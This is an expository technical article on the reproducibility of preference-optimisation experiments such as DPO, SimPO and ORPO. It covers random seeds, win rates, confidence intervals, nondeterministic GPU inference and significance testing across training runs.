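# Reproducibility of preference-optimisation experiments: random seeds, bootstrapped confidence intervals and English-only preference datasets

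## What a preference-optimisation experiment is and where chance enters it

Preference optimisation is a late stage in training a language model, when a model that can already write text and follow instructions learns from comparisons between answers. Each training example, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt and two answers, with the better one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The labels come from people or from another model, and training makes the model favour answers like the chosen ones. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method, DPO, which many later methods modify. Papers rank these methods by scores that often differ by only a point or two. Whether such a gap means anything depends on how much the scores would change if the experiment were repeated, and chance affects nearly every step.

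### One experiment from start to finish

For one line of results in *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an openly available chat model with 8 billion parameters. They took prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and sampled five answers to each prompt from this model at a temperature of 0.8 (temperature sets how freely a model departs from its most probable next word). A scoring model called PairRM rated the five answers; the highest-rated became the chosen answer and the lowest-rated the rejected one. DPO training then went through the pairs once, in batches of 128.

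Meng and colleagues tested the trained model on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended requests. GPT-4 Turbo served as the judge, a language model that decides which of two answers is better, and compared each of the model's answers with one that GPT-4 Turbo had also written. The DPO model won 37.9% of the comparisons, up from 25.3% for the starting model. A model trained with SimPO, Meng and colleagues' own method, won 40.5%.

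These percentages are win rates, the share of prompts on which a model's answer beats a baseline's. Calculating a win rate requires a rule for ties. Suppose a model wins 240 comparisons out of 500, ties 40 and loses 220. If the experimenter drops the ties, the win rate is 52.2%; if each tie counts as half a win, it is 52.0%; if ties count as losses, it is 48.0%, and the model seems weaker than the baseline. Rafailov and colleagues made their judge answer "A" or "B", which ruled out ties. Their human raters could say that they couldn't tell, and the researchers dropped those verdicts, about 1% of the total.

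The result depends just as much on the baseline. In a summarisation task, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, while those from PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method, beat them 57% of the time. When people compared the two methods' summaries directly, they preferred DPO's in 58% of judgments. This 58% can't be found by subtracting 57% from 61%, because both of those rates use human-written summaries as the baseline.

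### The DPO loss and its variants

A loss is the quantity that training tries to make small. The DPO loss is built from a log-ratio, which compares the probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ under two models:

$$s(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

For a dataset of $N$ preference pairs the loss is then

$$\text{loss}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[s(x_i,y_i^{+})-s(x_i,y_i^{-})\big]\Big)$$

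Here $x_i$ is the prompt of pair $i$, $y_i^{+}$ is its chosen answer and $y_i^{-}$ is its rejected one. Dividing the sum by $N$ gives the average over all pairs. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, assigns to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the starting model. The log-ratio $s$ therefore measures how much more or less probable an answer has become since training began. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that the experimenter picks.

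Before the first training step the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)$, or 0.693. If training then raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected one by 3, the difference between the log-ratios is 5. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss falls to $-\log\sigma(0.5)$, about 0.474.

The formula is derived from the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which first trains a reward model to score answers and then trains the language model to earn a high score, with a penalty (weighted by $\beta$) for drifting from the reference model. This problem has an exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues solved this expression for the reward, which equals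 $\beta$ times the log-ratio plus a term that depends only on the prompt. They then used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard assumption under which the probability of preferring one answer to another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards. The prompt-only term is the same for both answers, so it cancels and leaves the expression inside the loss. Minimising the loss therefore makes the recorded labels as probable as possible, without a separate reward model.

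A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference. Lambert points out in *Lecture 6* that the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while the chosen answer becomes less probable, provided the rejected answer loses probability faster. A falling loss is therefore weak evidence of better answers, which is one reason experimenters generate answers and have them judged.

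Four variants recur in the literature.

- IPO replaces the log-sigmoid with a squared error, which pulls every pair towards the same fixed margin, as *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) describes it, whereas the DPO loss keeps rewarding a wider one.
- *KTO* (2024) needs no pairs, only single answers that somebody has marked as desirable or undesirable.
- SimPO drops the reference model, uses the average log-probability per token (roughly, per word) so that length counts for less, and requires the chosen answer to lead by a set margin.
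- *ORPO* (2024) also drops the reference model, and adds a preference term to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate good answers.

Papers can give different formulas for the same method. In the IPO formula given by Meng and colleagues and by Lambert, setting the constant to 0.1 produces a target of 5 for the difference in log-ratios. In the formula in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), the same setting produces a target of 10. Two teams could therefore both report "IPO, 0.1" and have trained towards different targets.

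### Standard error, confidence interval, test

Suppose a new model wins 260 of 500 comparisons with a baseline, a win rate of 52%. Another 500 prompts of the same sort would have given a slightly different figure, and another 500 a different one again. The standard error is the standard deviation, or typical spread, that the figure would show over such repetitions. For a share $p$ out of $n$ independent comparisons it is

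$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.52\times0.48}{500}}\approx0.022,$$

or about 2.2 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval is calculated by a procedure whose intervals would contain the true value in 95% of repetitions. For a win rate like this one, the interval is usually calculated as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 47.6% to 56.4%. The 95% is a property of the procedure, not the probability that the true value lies in this particular range.

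To run a statistical test, researchers assume that the two models are equally good, so that the true win rate is 50%. They then calculate the p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as far from 50% as the one observed. For 260 wins in 500 comparisons, the p-value is about 40%. By convention, researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below 5%, which here would take at least 273 wins, or 54.6%. A win rate of 52% is therefore almost no evidence that the new model is better, but it isn't evidence that the models are equal either, since the confidence interval includes true win rates as high as 56%.

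Published gaps are often of this size. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 technical prompts, Meng and colleagues report win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct of 32.6% after DPO (95% interval 30.3 to 34.8) and 33.8% after SimPO (32.0 to 35.9). The intervals overlap from 32.0 to 34.8, more than half of each, so they alone do not justify ranking the methods on this benchmark. Because both models answered the same prompts, a prompt-by-prompt comparison could detect a smaller gap.

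In the 500-prompt example, the standard error includes chance variation from the choice of prompts, and also from generation and judging, because each comparison involves a fresh answer and a fresh verdict. It leaves out chance variation from training, because all 500 answers come from one trained model. If that training run happened to turn out well, all 500 answers benefit. Adding more prompts will shrink the standard error towards zero without reducing the uncertainty from training.

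### Where chance enters, and what a seed can fix

Computers generate "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a given value, the seed, so the same seed gives the same numbers. An experiment may use several seeds: a training seed, a sampling seed for generating answers, and a bootstrap seed for the resampling that many papers use to compute confidence intervals.

| Step | What could have come out differently | What a seed can fix |
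|---|---|---|
| Drawing and labelling the pairs | The prompts, the candidate answers, the labels | The sampling of candidate answers, but not a person's choice between them |
| Training | The order of the pairs; the starting values of any newly added weights | Both, if the seed reaches every part of the code |
| Generation | Each word that the model samples | The draws, given the same software and hardware |
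| Judging | Which answer the judge reads first; the verdict, if the judge samples it | The order; the verdict only if the judge's operator allows it |
| Test prompts | Other prompts could have been in the test | A random selection from a larger pool, but not the contents of the pool |
| Resampling | Which resamples the bootstrap draws | All of it |

Three of these sources have names in the literature. Prompt variance is variation due to the choice of test prompts, generation variance is variation between a model's answers to the same prompt, and seed variance is variation between models whose training differed only in the seed.

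The size of these chance effects differs a good deal between experiments. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) isolates seed variance fairly cleanly. It trained models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and scored them by exact match with the right answer, so no judge added variation. The models always took the most probable next word, so sampling added none either. At 1.5 billion parameters, three DPO runs averaged 49.08% with a standard deviation of 0.61 points, while the standard deviation for KTO was 1.77 points. At 3 billion parameters, two DPO runs scored 16.45% and 12.43%. Two or three runs give only a rough idea of the spread, but this four-point difference between runs of one method is larger than many of the differences that papers report between methods.

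The labels can matter even more. Meng and colleagues kept their Llama-3 set-up but replaced PairRM with a stronger scoring model, ArmoRM, to choose the best and worst answers. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 40.3% to 48.2% for DPO and from 44.7% to 53.7% for SimPO. They also changed SimPO's constants, so the new labels may not account for all of its nine-point gain. Still, each method's gain is larger than the gap between the two methods under either set of labels.

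Replacing the labeller and wording the judge's instructions are both decisions, so fixing a random seed does not control their effects. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare DPO's summaries with PPO's under two prompts. DPO won 47% of the time when the prompt simply requested the better summary, and 54% when it also told the judge to value concision. The choice of prompt therefore changed which method appeared better. If GPT-4 judged the same 150 or so comparisons as the human raters, the standard error on each figure is about four points, and neither differs clearly from 50%. The human raters preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time but agreed with one another on only 65% of these comparisons, so the human judgements used to check GPT-4 are noisy too.

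### Three questions behind the word "reproducible"

In a paper, "reproducible" can mean any of three things, and evidence for one of them may give no support to the others.

Getting the same number from the same code requires keeping track of the seeds, software versions, data files, and the exact judge and its prompt. Li's first DPO runs at 1.5 billion parameters gave identical results, 51.18% on each of three seeds, but this was because of a fault. The training seed never reached the component that shuffles the data, so Li had in effect run one experiment three times.

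Testing whether a new training run gives the same conclusion requires changing the seed. After Li fixed the fault and retrained, DPO's average was about two points lower, at 49.08%, but Li reports that the ranking of the methods did not change. Reproducing the ranking is more useful than reproducing the exact average. The ranking is more certain for some pairs of methods than for others. With three runs per method, SimPO trailed DPO by ten points, while KTO led DPO by two, with a spread for KTO nearly as large as its lead.

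Rerunning an experiment, whether with the same seed or a hundred different ones, cannot show whether its conclusion holds on other data or in other languages, because every run uses the same preference pairs and the same test. In Meng and colleagues' results with the PairRM labels, IPO scored 30.5% on Arena-Hard, behind both DPO and SimPO. With the ArmoRM labels, it scored 36.6%, ahead of SimPO at 36.5% and DPO at 35.2%. The lead over SimPO is far too small to mean anything, but IPO is no longer clearly third.

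The two papers also report different results for SimPO. Meng and colleagues found it better than DPO in nearly all their chat comparisons, whereas in Li's mathematics experiments it was the worst method at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion. Settings may explain part of the difference, since Li ran SimPO with $\beta=0.1$ and Meng and colleagues recommend values between 2.0 and 2.5. Until somebody varies the settings, the data and the model size separately, the claim that SimPO beats DPO applies only to particular experiments.

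The third question also covers language. If the preference pairs and test prompts are all in English, repeating the training will show how stable the result is in English but will not measure the win rate in Swahili or Korean.

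## Setting, recording and checking random seeds

To rerun an experiment exactly, or to change one random choice and keep the rest fixed, an experimenter has to know every place where the code draws random numbers. In preference optimisation, these draws start before training and continue after the judge has finished.

### What each seed controls

The first seed determines which prompts go into training and which are held out for testing. If a model writes the candidate answers, as in Meng and colleagues' experiment, another seed affects those answers. The seeds may no longer reproduce the same data if the shuffling routine or the generating model changes, so saving the finished lists of prompts and pairs is safer than relying on regenerating them.

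During training, the shuffle seed sets the order of the preference pairs and therefore which pairs share a batch. Dropout, which zeroes a random fraction of the network's internal values at each step, also needs random numbers, though many fine-tuning runs leave it off. Random starting weights matter only when training adds new weights to the model, which ordinary DPO does not do. LoRA freezes the model and trains pairs of small matrices alongside it. Usually one matrix in each pair starts at random values and the other at zero, so their product is zero. The model therefore behaves exactly like the reference at first, but the random matrix still affects the course of training. Without dropout or LoRA, the order of the preference pairs may be the only random choice in the training run.

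After training, the sampling seed controls the model's answers, and another seed sets the order in which the judge receives them. That order matters because a judge's verdict can depend on position. The bootstrap seed comes last and causes the least trouble. If changing it visibly moves the interval, more resamples are needed.

### Why one global seed is not enough

Many scripts set a single seed at the top, often 42, and use it for everything. A random-number generator produces its numbers in a fixed sequence, so adding one draw to the data-loading code shifts every later draw from that generator, and seed 42 no longer reproduces the earlier run. The problem is worst in text generation, because sampling uses random numbers for every token. With a shared generator, the answer to prompt 200 depends on how long the first 199 answers were.

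Some inference engines, the programs that run a trained model, therefore let the user attach a seed to each request. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the SGLang engine does this. The engine uses the seed to compute a random-looking number for each candidate token, adds it to that token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, which makes this equivalent to sampling from the model's probabilities. The same input and seed always give the same token.

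A global seed also makes it impossible to tell where variation comes from. Changing it from 42 to 43 may change the test split, the order of the training pairs, the sampled answers and the order in which the judge reads them, so the difference between the two runs mixes all four effects. With separate seeds, an experimenter can vary only the training seed to measure the variance it causes, or train DPO and SimPO on the pairs in the same order so that a difference in order cannot favour either.

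A script can derive all seven seeds from one master number by hashing it with each component's name, such as "shuffle" or "judge-order". Adding a component then doesn't change the existing seeds. For choices made prompt by prompt, the hash can include the prompt's ID. Otherwise, deleting one faulty prompt may reverse the reading order for all the prompts after it. The log should list the derived seeds as well as the master number. Even a complete list records only what the experimenter intended, which can differ greatly from what the code did, as the next case shows.

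### The DistributedSampler failure

When several GPUs train one model on different shares of the data, they must all use the same shuffled order to divide it. PyTorch's DistributedSampler handles this, shuffling with its own seed, which is 0 by default. Setting PyTorch's global seed does not change that seed.

Li's training seed did not change the order of the preference pairs, and nothing else in training was random. The updates under seeds 42, 123 and 456 were therefore byte-for-byte identical, and DPO scored 51.18% at 1.5 billion parameters under all three. At 0.5 billion parameters, five of the six methods gave identical scores across seeds. IPO's score fell from 34.65% to 34.19% on one seed, and Li does not explain why.

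After repairing the code, Li retrained five methods at 1.5 billion parameters, including plain supervised fine-tuning (SFT):

| Method | Before the repair | Seed 42 | Seed 123 | Seed 456 | Mean after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.66 | 53.90 | 55.19 | 53.98 | 54.36 |
| IPO | 52.39 | 52.54 | 52.16 | 52.01 | 52.24 |
| KTO | 51.71 | 51.33 | 53.22 | 48.90 | 51.15 |
| DPO | 51.18 | 49.58 | 49.43 | 48.22 | 49.08 |
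| SimPO | 43.44 | 36.85 | 38.06 | 41.09 | 38.67 |

The old scores for DPO and SimPO are higher than any of their three new ones, and all five means fell. Every old run used the same order, which may have favoured all the methods by chance. Something else may also have changed between the two rounds, and the published figures can't separate these explanations. The standard deviation of 0.61 points that Li gives for the new DPO runs slightly underestimates the variation between seeds, because it divides the sum of the squared deviations by three. The usual formula for a sample divides by two and gives 0.75.

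Other figures in the same study raise doubts about whether the sampler was the only fault and whether the repair reached every run. At 7 billion parameters Li used LoRA, and SFT, DPO and SimPO each again scored exactly the same on different seeds. Under the usual LoRA scheme, different seeds would have produced different starting matrices, so the seed probably failed to reach them as well. The reruns covered only 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, so SimPO's first place at 7 billion rests on effectively one run per method. At 3 billion, DPO with seed 42 scored 16.45% both before and after the repair, and SimPO's score stayed at 6.90%. These matches could be coincidence, and a record of which pairs each run used, and in what order, would show whether they are.

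### Checks that catch a broken seed

Li advises researchers always to verify that the seed reaches every part of a distributed training pipeline. Li suspects that it fails to do so in other studies too, but did not test any. Three short runs are enough to check for this fault, two with the same seed and one with a different seed.

Two runs with the same seed should have the same loss at every step, to the last digit, and the same checksum of the saved weights (a short code computed from a file, which changes if any byte changes). If they differ, some source of randomness is still uncontrolled.

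The run with the different seed must give a different checksum. Comparing losses also works after ten or twenty steps, when they should differ. The first step can't distinguish the runs because the DPO loss always starts at 0.693, and the second step can give 0.693 as well if the learning rate warms up from zero, as it often does.

Test accuracy is a poor substitute for either comparison. In Li's comparison of twenty DPO variants, twelve ended training with byte-identical losses on all five seeds, yet the reported accuracies of all twenty vary across seeds. Either the variation arose after training or the losses and accuracies come from different runs, and in both cases it does not measure the effect of the seed.

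The most direct check is to log the IDs of the examples in the first few batches, separately for each GPU and again at the start of each epoch (one pass through the data). This would have exposed the DistributedSampler fault within seconds, because the lists would have been identical under seeds 42 and 123. The log also shows whether GPUs are training on overlapping shares of the data and whether the order repeats in every epoch, as it does with DistributedSampler when the training loop never calls `set_epoch`.

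These checks take little compute. On one H100 GPU, a complete DPO run took Li about four minutes at 0.5 billion parameters and twenty minutes at 1.5 billion. The other seeds need the same kind of check. Changing the sampling seed should change the answers but not the checksum of the weights, and changing the judge-order seed should change neither.

### Rounding, batch size and hardware

Even a seed that reaches every component controls only the random draws, and the arithmetic can vary too. A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example in which adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ yields 0, while subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself and then adding 0.1 yields 0.1.

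A model can give different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero, even though it always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, the most frequent of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

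Researchers disagree about why the order of addition changes. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to parallel GPU threads, which run in a varying order. Thinking Machines Lab rejects that explanation for generation, pointing out that a GPU can multiply the same two matrices 1,000 times and return the same bits each time. It attributes the change to batch size instead. A server processes many requests together, and its kernels (the small programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU) split up a sum differently for small and large batches. In an example from *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a kernel with only one row of four numbers to add may split it between two processors and compute $(a+b)+(c+d)$. With four rows, it gives each processor whole rows and adds $a+b+c+d$ from left to right. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the user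 can't control which of the two sums it computes.

The batch-size explanation fits the evidence better, because Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers after replacing the kernels with ones that always add in the same order. LMSYS tested SGLang on an 8-billion-parameter model and found up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials in the normal mode, and one in the deterministic mode.

Most rounding differences have no visible effect, but they can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one set-up; in another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. After such a change, the rest of the answer can diverge.

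To measure the effect on scores, Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero in twelve set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. In BF16, the 16-bit number format that most researchers use, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the set-ups. This figure is unusually large, though people often cite it as typical. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and the model writes very long solutions in which one early flip can change everything after it. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. For the two ordinary chat models in the study, the standard deviation ranged from 0.8 to 1.9 points across three benchmarks. This range is a more realistic guide for preference optimisation, and it is still as large as many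 published gaps between methods.

Changes in the batch alone can account for some of this. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, changed only the load on an SGLang server and got different answers on 33 of GSM8K's 1,319 problems. If each change were equally likely to gain or lose a correct answer, the score would typically shift by about six problems, or 0.4 points. That is smaller than the seed variance in Li's DPO runs on the same test, but not negligible in comparison.

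Hardware and software also affect results. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, report that outputs can change with the number of GPUs a model is split across, and they wrote kernels that give bit-identical results for any number of GPUs. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that driver and library versions can also alter a result under a fixed seed. A logged seed is therefore of limited use unless the log also includes the GPU model, the number of GPUs, the batch size, the number format and the software versions.

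Training runs with the same seed can also diverge because of how gradients are computed for attention, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another. Widely used code lets processors add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, and the order affects rounding. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation for variation in generation, but it does apply to training. LMSYS lists settings that removed this variation in a reinforcement-learning pipeline: an older version of the attention code (FlashAttention 2 instead of 3), PyTorch's `use_deterministic_algorithms`, and fixed choices for the libraries that multiply matrices and pass data between GPUs. With these settings, two training runs of an 8-billion-parameter model produced identical curves.

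### Hosted models

If another company runs the judge, the experimenter cannot set any of this. The company chooses the batch size and hardware, and may replace the model without changing its name. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier study of hosted models in which the best and worst outcomes of supposedly deterministic runs differed by as much as 70% on a task. Most tasks will show far smaller differences, but sending a sampling seed to such a service does not guarantee repeatable results.

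For every comparison, the experimenter can save the judge model's full version name, the date, the judge's prompt, both answers and the raw verdict. Anyone can then recompute the win rate and its confidence interval years later, even without access to the judge. If the judge is no longer available, a follow-up experiment would have to send the old and new answers together to a current one.

### Deterministic inference and its cost

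Several systems now make generation repeatable for models that researchers run themselves. Thinking Machines Lab's kernels add numbers in the same order for every batch size, and SGLang's deterministic mode builds on them. Yuan and colleagues instead reduce rounding error. Calculating in FP32, a 32-bit format, cut the share of MATH500 problems with diverging answers from over 90% to 2.2%, but doubled memory use and running time. Their LayerCast method stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits only for each calculation, but up to 3.4% of answers still diverged.

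CoRun, from Zhao and colleagues, keeps the standard fast kernels and controls the batch. It processes each prompt alone, then pads the batch to a constant size while generating the answers. It also ties the random numbers to the request, so that an answer doesn't change when the request moves to another position in the batch. Xin and colleagues observe that many fast kernels already give results independent of the batch, and that the variation comes from how the engine chooses among them. Their system, Detent, finds the few values that determine this choice and fixes them before the server starts.

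| System | What it holds fixed | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels (Thinking Machines Lab) | The order of addition | 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 short answers |
| SGLang's deterministic mode (LMSYS) | The order of addition | 34% slower on average with its two faster attention libraries |
| LayerCast (Yuan and colleagues) | Nothing; it calculates in 32 bits | 34% less memory than full FP32 |
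| CoRun (Zhao and colleagues) | The size of the batch | 32.6 milliseconds per step, against 19.4 for standard kernels and 88.4 for batch-invariant ones |
| Detent (Xin and colleagues) | The choice of kernel | 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard time per token |

These overheads were measured on different models, machines and workloads, so the rows can't be ranked. Even the same mode's overhead can look small or large depending on the setup. LMSYS measured SGLang's deterministic mode on one GPU with an 8-billion-parameter model, while Xin and colleagues served larger models on four GPUs to simulated users and found that it took between 1.59 and 6.34 times the standard time per token. On a shared server, the mode can also slow down requests from users who didn't ask for repeatability. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a case in which one request that needed determinism cut the throughput of its whole batch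 by 56%.

Few of these objections apply to someone testing a trained model on 500 or 805 prompts. Generation takes minutes, so a 50% slowdown adds little compared with training time. The flag `--enable-deterministic-inference` turns the mode on in SGLang; in vLLM, another common engine, the setting is `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1`. The *Batch Invariance* documentation page for an earlier vLLM release described the feature as a beta for GPUs of the H100 generation or newer. Without either setting, it is often enough to send the same prompts in the same batches on the same machine, with caching off, because identical batches repeat the same arithmetic. The guarantees also have limits; CoRun's, for example, does not cover other hardware, kernel versions or number formats, or a different split across GPUs.

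### Why an exact repeat is not new evidence

Suppose a model sampled at an ordinary temperature would beat the baseline on a certain prompt 60% of the time. At temperature zero, a deterministic engine returns the same answer every time, and that answer either wins or loses. Judging it a thousand times can show how consistent the judge is, but can't estimate the 60% win rate. Fixing the sampling seed at a higher temperature has the same effect with a different answer. Scores at temperature zero also may not apply to users who sample at higher temperatures.

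Yuan and colleagues' results show how a fixed seed can hide variation. They sampled 16 answers to each AIME'24 problem at a temperature of 0.7 and repeated this in six set-ups. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the standard deviation of average accuracy across set-ups was 0.71 points in BF16 and exactly zero in FP32. A spread of zero is only plausible if every set-up used the same sampling seeds and so produced essentially the same answers. Yuan and colleagues interpret the BF16 spread as extra variance caused by low precision, but it may be mostly ordinary generation variance. Once rounding changes a token, the rest of the answer is in effect a new sample, and the average moves as it would under a new seed. If so, FP32 made the score easier to repeat without making it a better estimate of the model's average accuracy.

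Their practical advice holds under either interpretation. Researchers who can do only one run at temperature zero should use FP32, and those who can do more should sample repeatedly and report the mean with error bars.

A fixed training seed is useful for finding bugs, but it has the same limit. Before the repair, Li's three DPO runs had the same score (a standard deviation of zero), so a confidence interval computed from them would have had zero width. None of the three repaired runs reached that score.

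## Repeating the training run and testing the difference between methods

SimPO and DPO are training procedures, and each would produce a somewhat different model every time someone ran it. To show that SimPO beats DPO, researchers therefore have to run each procedure several times with different training seeds and check whether the gap between the methods is large compared with the spread among runs of the same method.

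### Why more test prompts cannot replace more training runs

Because a lucky training run improves all of a model's answers, they are not independent evidence about the method. The loss of information is easy to calculate. If the scores of any two answers from one run have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ answers are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use this formula for panels of judges that tend to make the same mistakes, but it holds for any set of equally correlated scores. Suppose a method's average accuracy is 50% and the true accuracy of its runs varies with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. The score of a single answer, 0 or 100, has a standard deviation of 50 points, so $\rho=2.2^2/50^2\approx0.0019$. If one trained model answers the 1,319 problems of GSM8K, its answers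 are worth about 370 answers that each came from a freshly trained model. A million problems would be worth fewer than 520.

The training run is therefore the unit of replication for a claim about a method, and the sample size is the number of runs, however many prompts each model answers. When someone is choosing between two released models, seed variance doesn't matter and testing on more prompts helps.

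The runs also have to vary in whatever respect the claim is meant to cover. For example, redrawing the preference pairs for each run would usually widen the spread of results and justify a broader claim.

### A study of twenty DPO losses

Li trained plain DPO and 19 variants of it with five seeds each, 100 runs in all. The starting model was Qwen 2.5 Instruct with 1.5 billion parameters, which scored 31.2% on GSM8K before this training. Li built the preference pairs from the model's own answers to GSM8K's training problems. Some variants replace the log-sigmoid with another function and some drop the reference model, while others reweight the pairs or allow for wrong labels. Half of the results are in this table:

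| Method | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89 | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.62 | 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| SPPO | 52.60 | 1.45 | +2.84 | 0.052 |
| IPO | 52.36 | 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| CDPO | 50.72 | 1.89 | +0.96 | 0.49 |
| KTO | 50.48 | 2.11 | +0.71 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.76 | 2.27 | – | – |
| BetaDPO | 45.75 | 4.31 | −4.02 | 0.11 |
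| AlphaPO | 41.68 | 5.13 | −8.08 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.23 | 2.12 | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

Eleven variants had a higher average score than DPO and eight had a lower one. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Li found no variant significantly better than DPO and only SimPO significantly worse. Li concludes that practitioners can safely use plain DPO and that the choice of loss function changes the score by about one point. Li compares this with an earlier finding that most variants of GANs, a family of image generators, did not beat the original under equal conditions.

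### Welch's test for ORPO against DPO

The p-values come from Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard error of that difference:

$$t=\frac{m_1-m_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1+s_2^2/n_2}}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two methods' average scores, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations across their runs, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of runs. For ORPO and DPO the standard error is

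$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60^2}{5}+\frac{2.27^2}{5}}=\sqrt{0.072+1.031}\approx1.05,$$

and $t=4.12/1.05\approx3.9$.

If the true standard deviations were known, a difference of 3.9 standard errors would be overwhelming evidence. But five runs give only a rough estimate of each one, and an estimate that happens to be too small inflates $t$. The t-distribution allows for this by giving extreme values more probability, especially when it has few degrees of freedom. Welch's formula for the degrees of freedom gives

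$$\frac{(0.072+1.031)^2}{0.072^2/4+1.031^2/4}\approx4.6,$$

where each 4 is the number of runs minus one. With 4.6 degrees of freedom, two equally good methods would produce a $t$ at least this far from zero in 1.3% of experiments. The 95% confidence interval for ORPO's lead runs from 1.3 to 6.9 points.

Student's t-test assumes that both methods have the same spread. It would use 8 degrees of freedom here and give a p-value of about 0.004. The assumption is doubtful because DPO's standard deviation is almost four times ORPO's. Nearly all of the standard error comes from the five DPO runs, which supply 4 degrees of freedom, so Welch's test uses 4.6 rather than 8.

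AlphaPO trails DPO by eight points, twice the size of ORPO's lead, but its p-value is higher than ORPO's because its results vary so much from run to run.

### Correcting for nineteen comparisons

A p-value of 0.013 would pass the usual 5% threshold if Li had tested only ORPO, but Li tested 19 variants. If every variant were exactly as good as DPO and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would look significantly different would be $1-0.95^{19}$, or 62%. Li's tests all share the same five DPO runs, so they are not independent and the exact figure differs, but the chance of a false finding is still well above 5%.

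The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives $0.05/19\approx0.0026$. This keeps the chance of any false finding at 5% or less. ORPO fails the corrected test and, with these spreads, would have needed a lead of about 6.3 points to pass.

Holm's method and the Benjamini–Hochberg method are less strict than Bonferroni's. Holm's compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/19, the next with 0.05/18 and so on, until a p-value exceeds its threshold. Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of false findings among the results that a paper calls significant. On Li's p-values, both methods find only SimPO significant, so the result doesn't depend on Bonferroni's strictness.

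The count has to include every comparison the researchers made, published or not. A team that tries 19 losses and reports only the best one, with a p-value of 0.013, has the same problem as Li but hides it from readers. The remedy is to retrain the best candidate and the baseline with fresh seeds. This is a single planned comparison, so the ordinary 5% threshold applies. With the spreads in the table, ten new runs each of ORPO and DPO would detect a true lead of 2.5 points about 86% of the time. Li's 100 runs took about 30 GPU-hours, so these 20 would take about six.

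### What three, five and ten seeds can detect

The power of a test is the probability that it will detect a real difference of a given size. According to Li, five seeds give 80% power to detect differences of one point or more, which Li equates with a Cohen's d of at least 0.8. Cohen's d is the difference divided by the standard deviation of the runs, so one point corresponds to 0.8 only if that standard deviation is 1.25 points. DPO's standard deviation was 2.27 points, and the median for all twenty methods was 2.2.

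The claim would be wrong even with the smaller spread. Detecting a Cohen's d of 0.8 with 80% power takes 26 runs per method. With five runs per method, the power is about 20% at the 5% threshold and 2% at the corrected threshold. If the true difference is one point and the standard deviation is 2.2, the power with five runs is about 10% and 1% at those thresholds.

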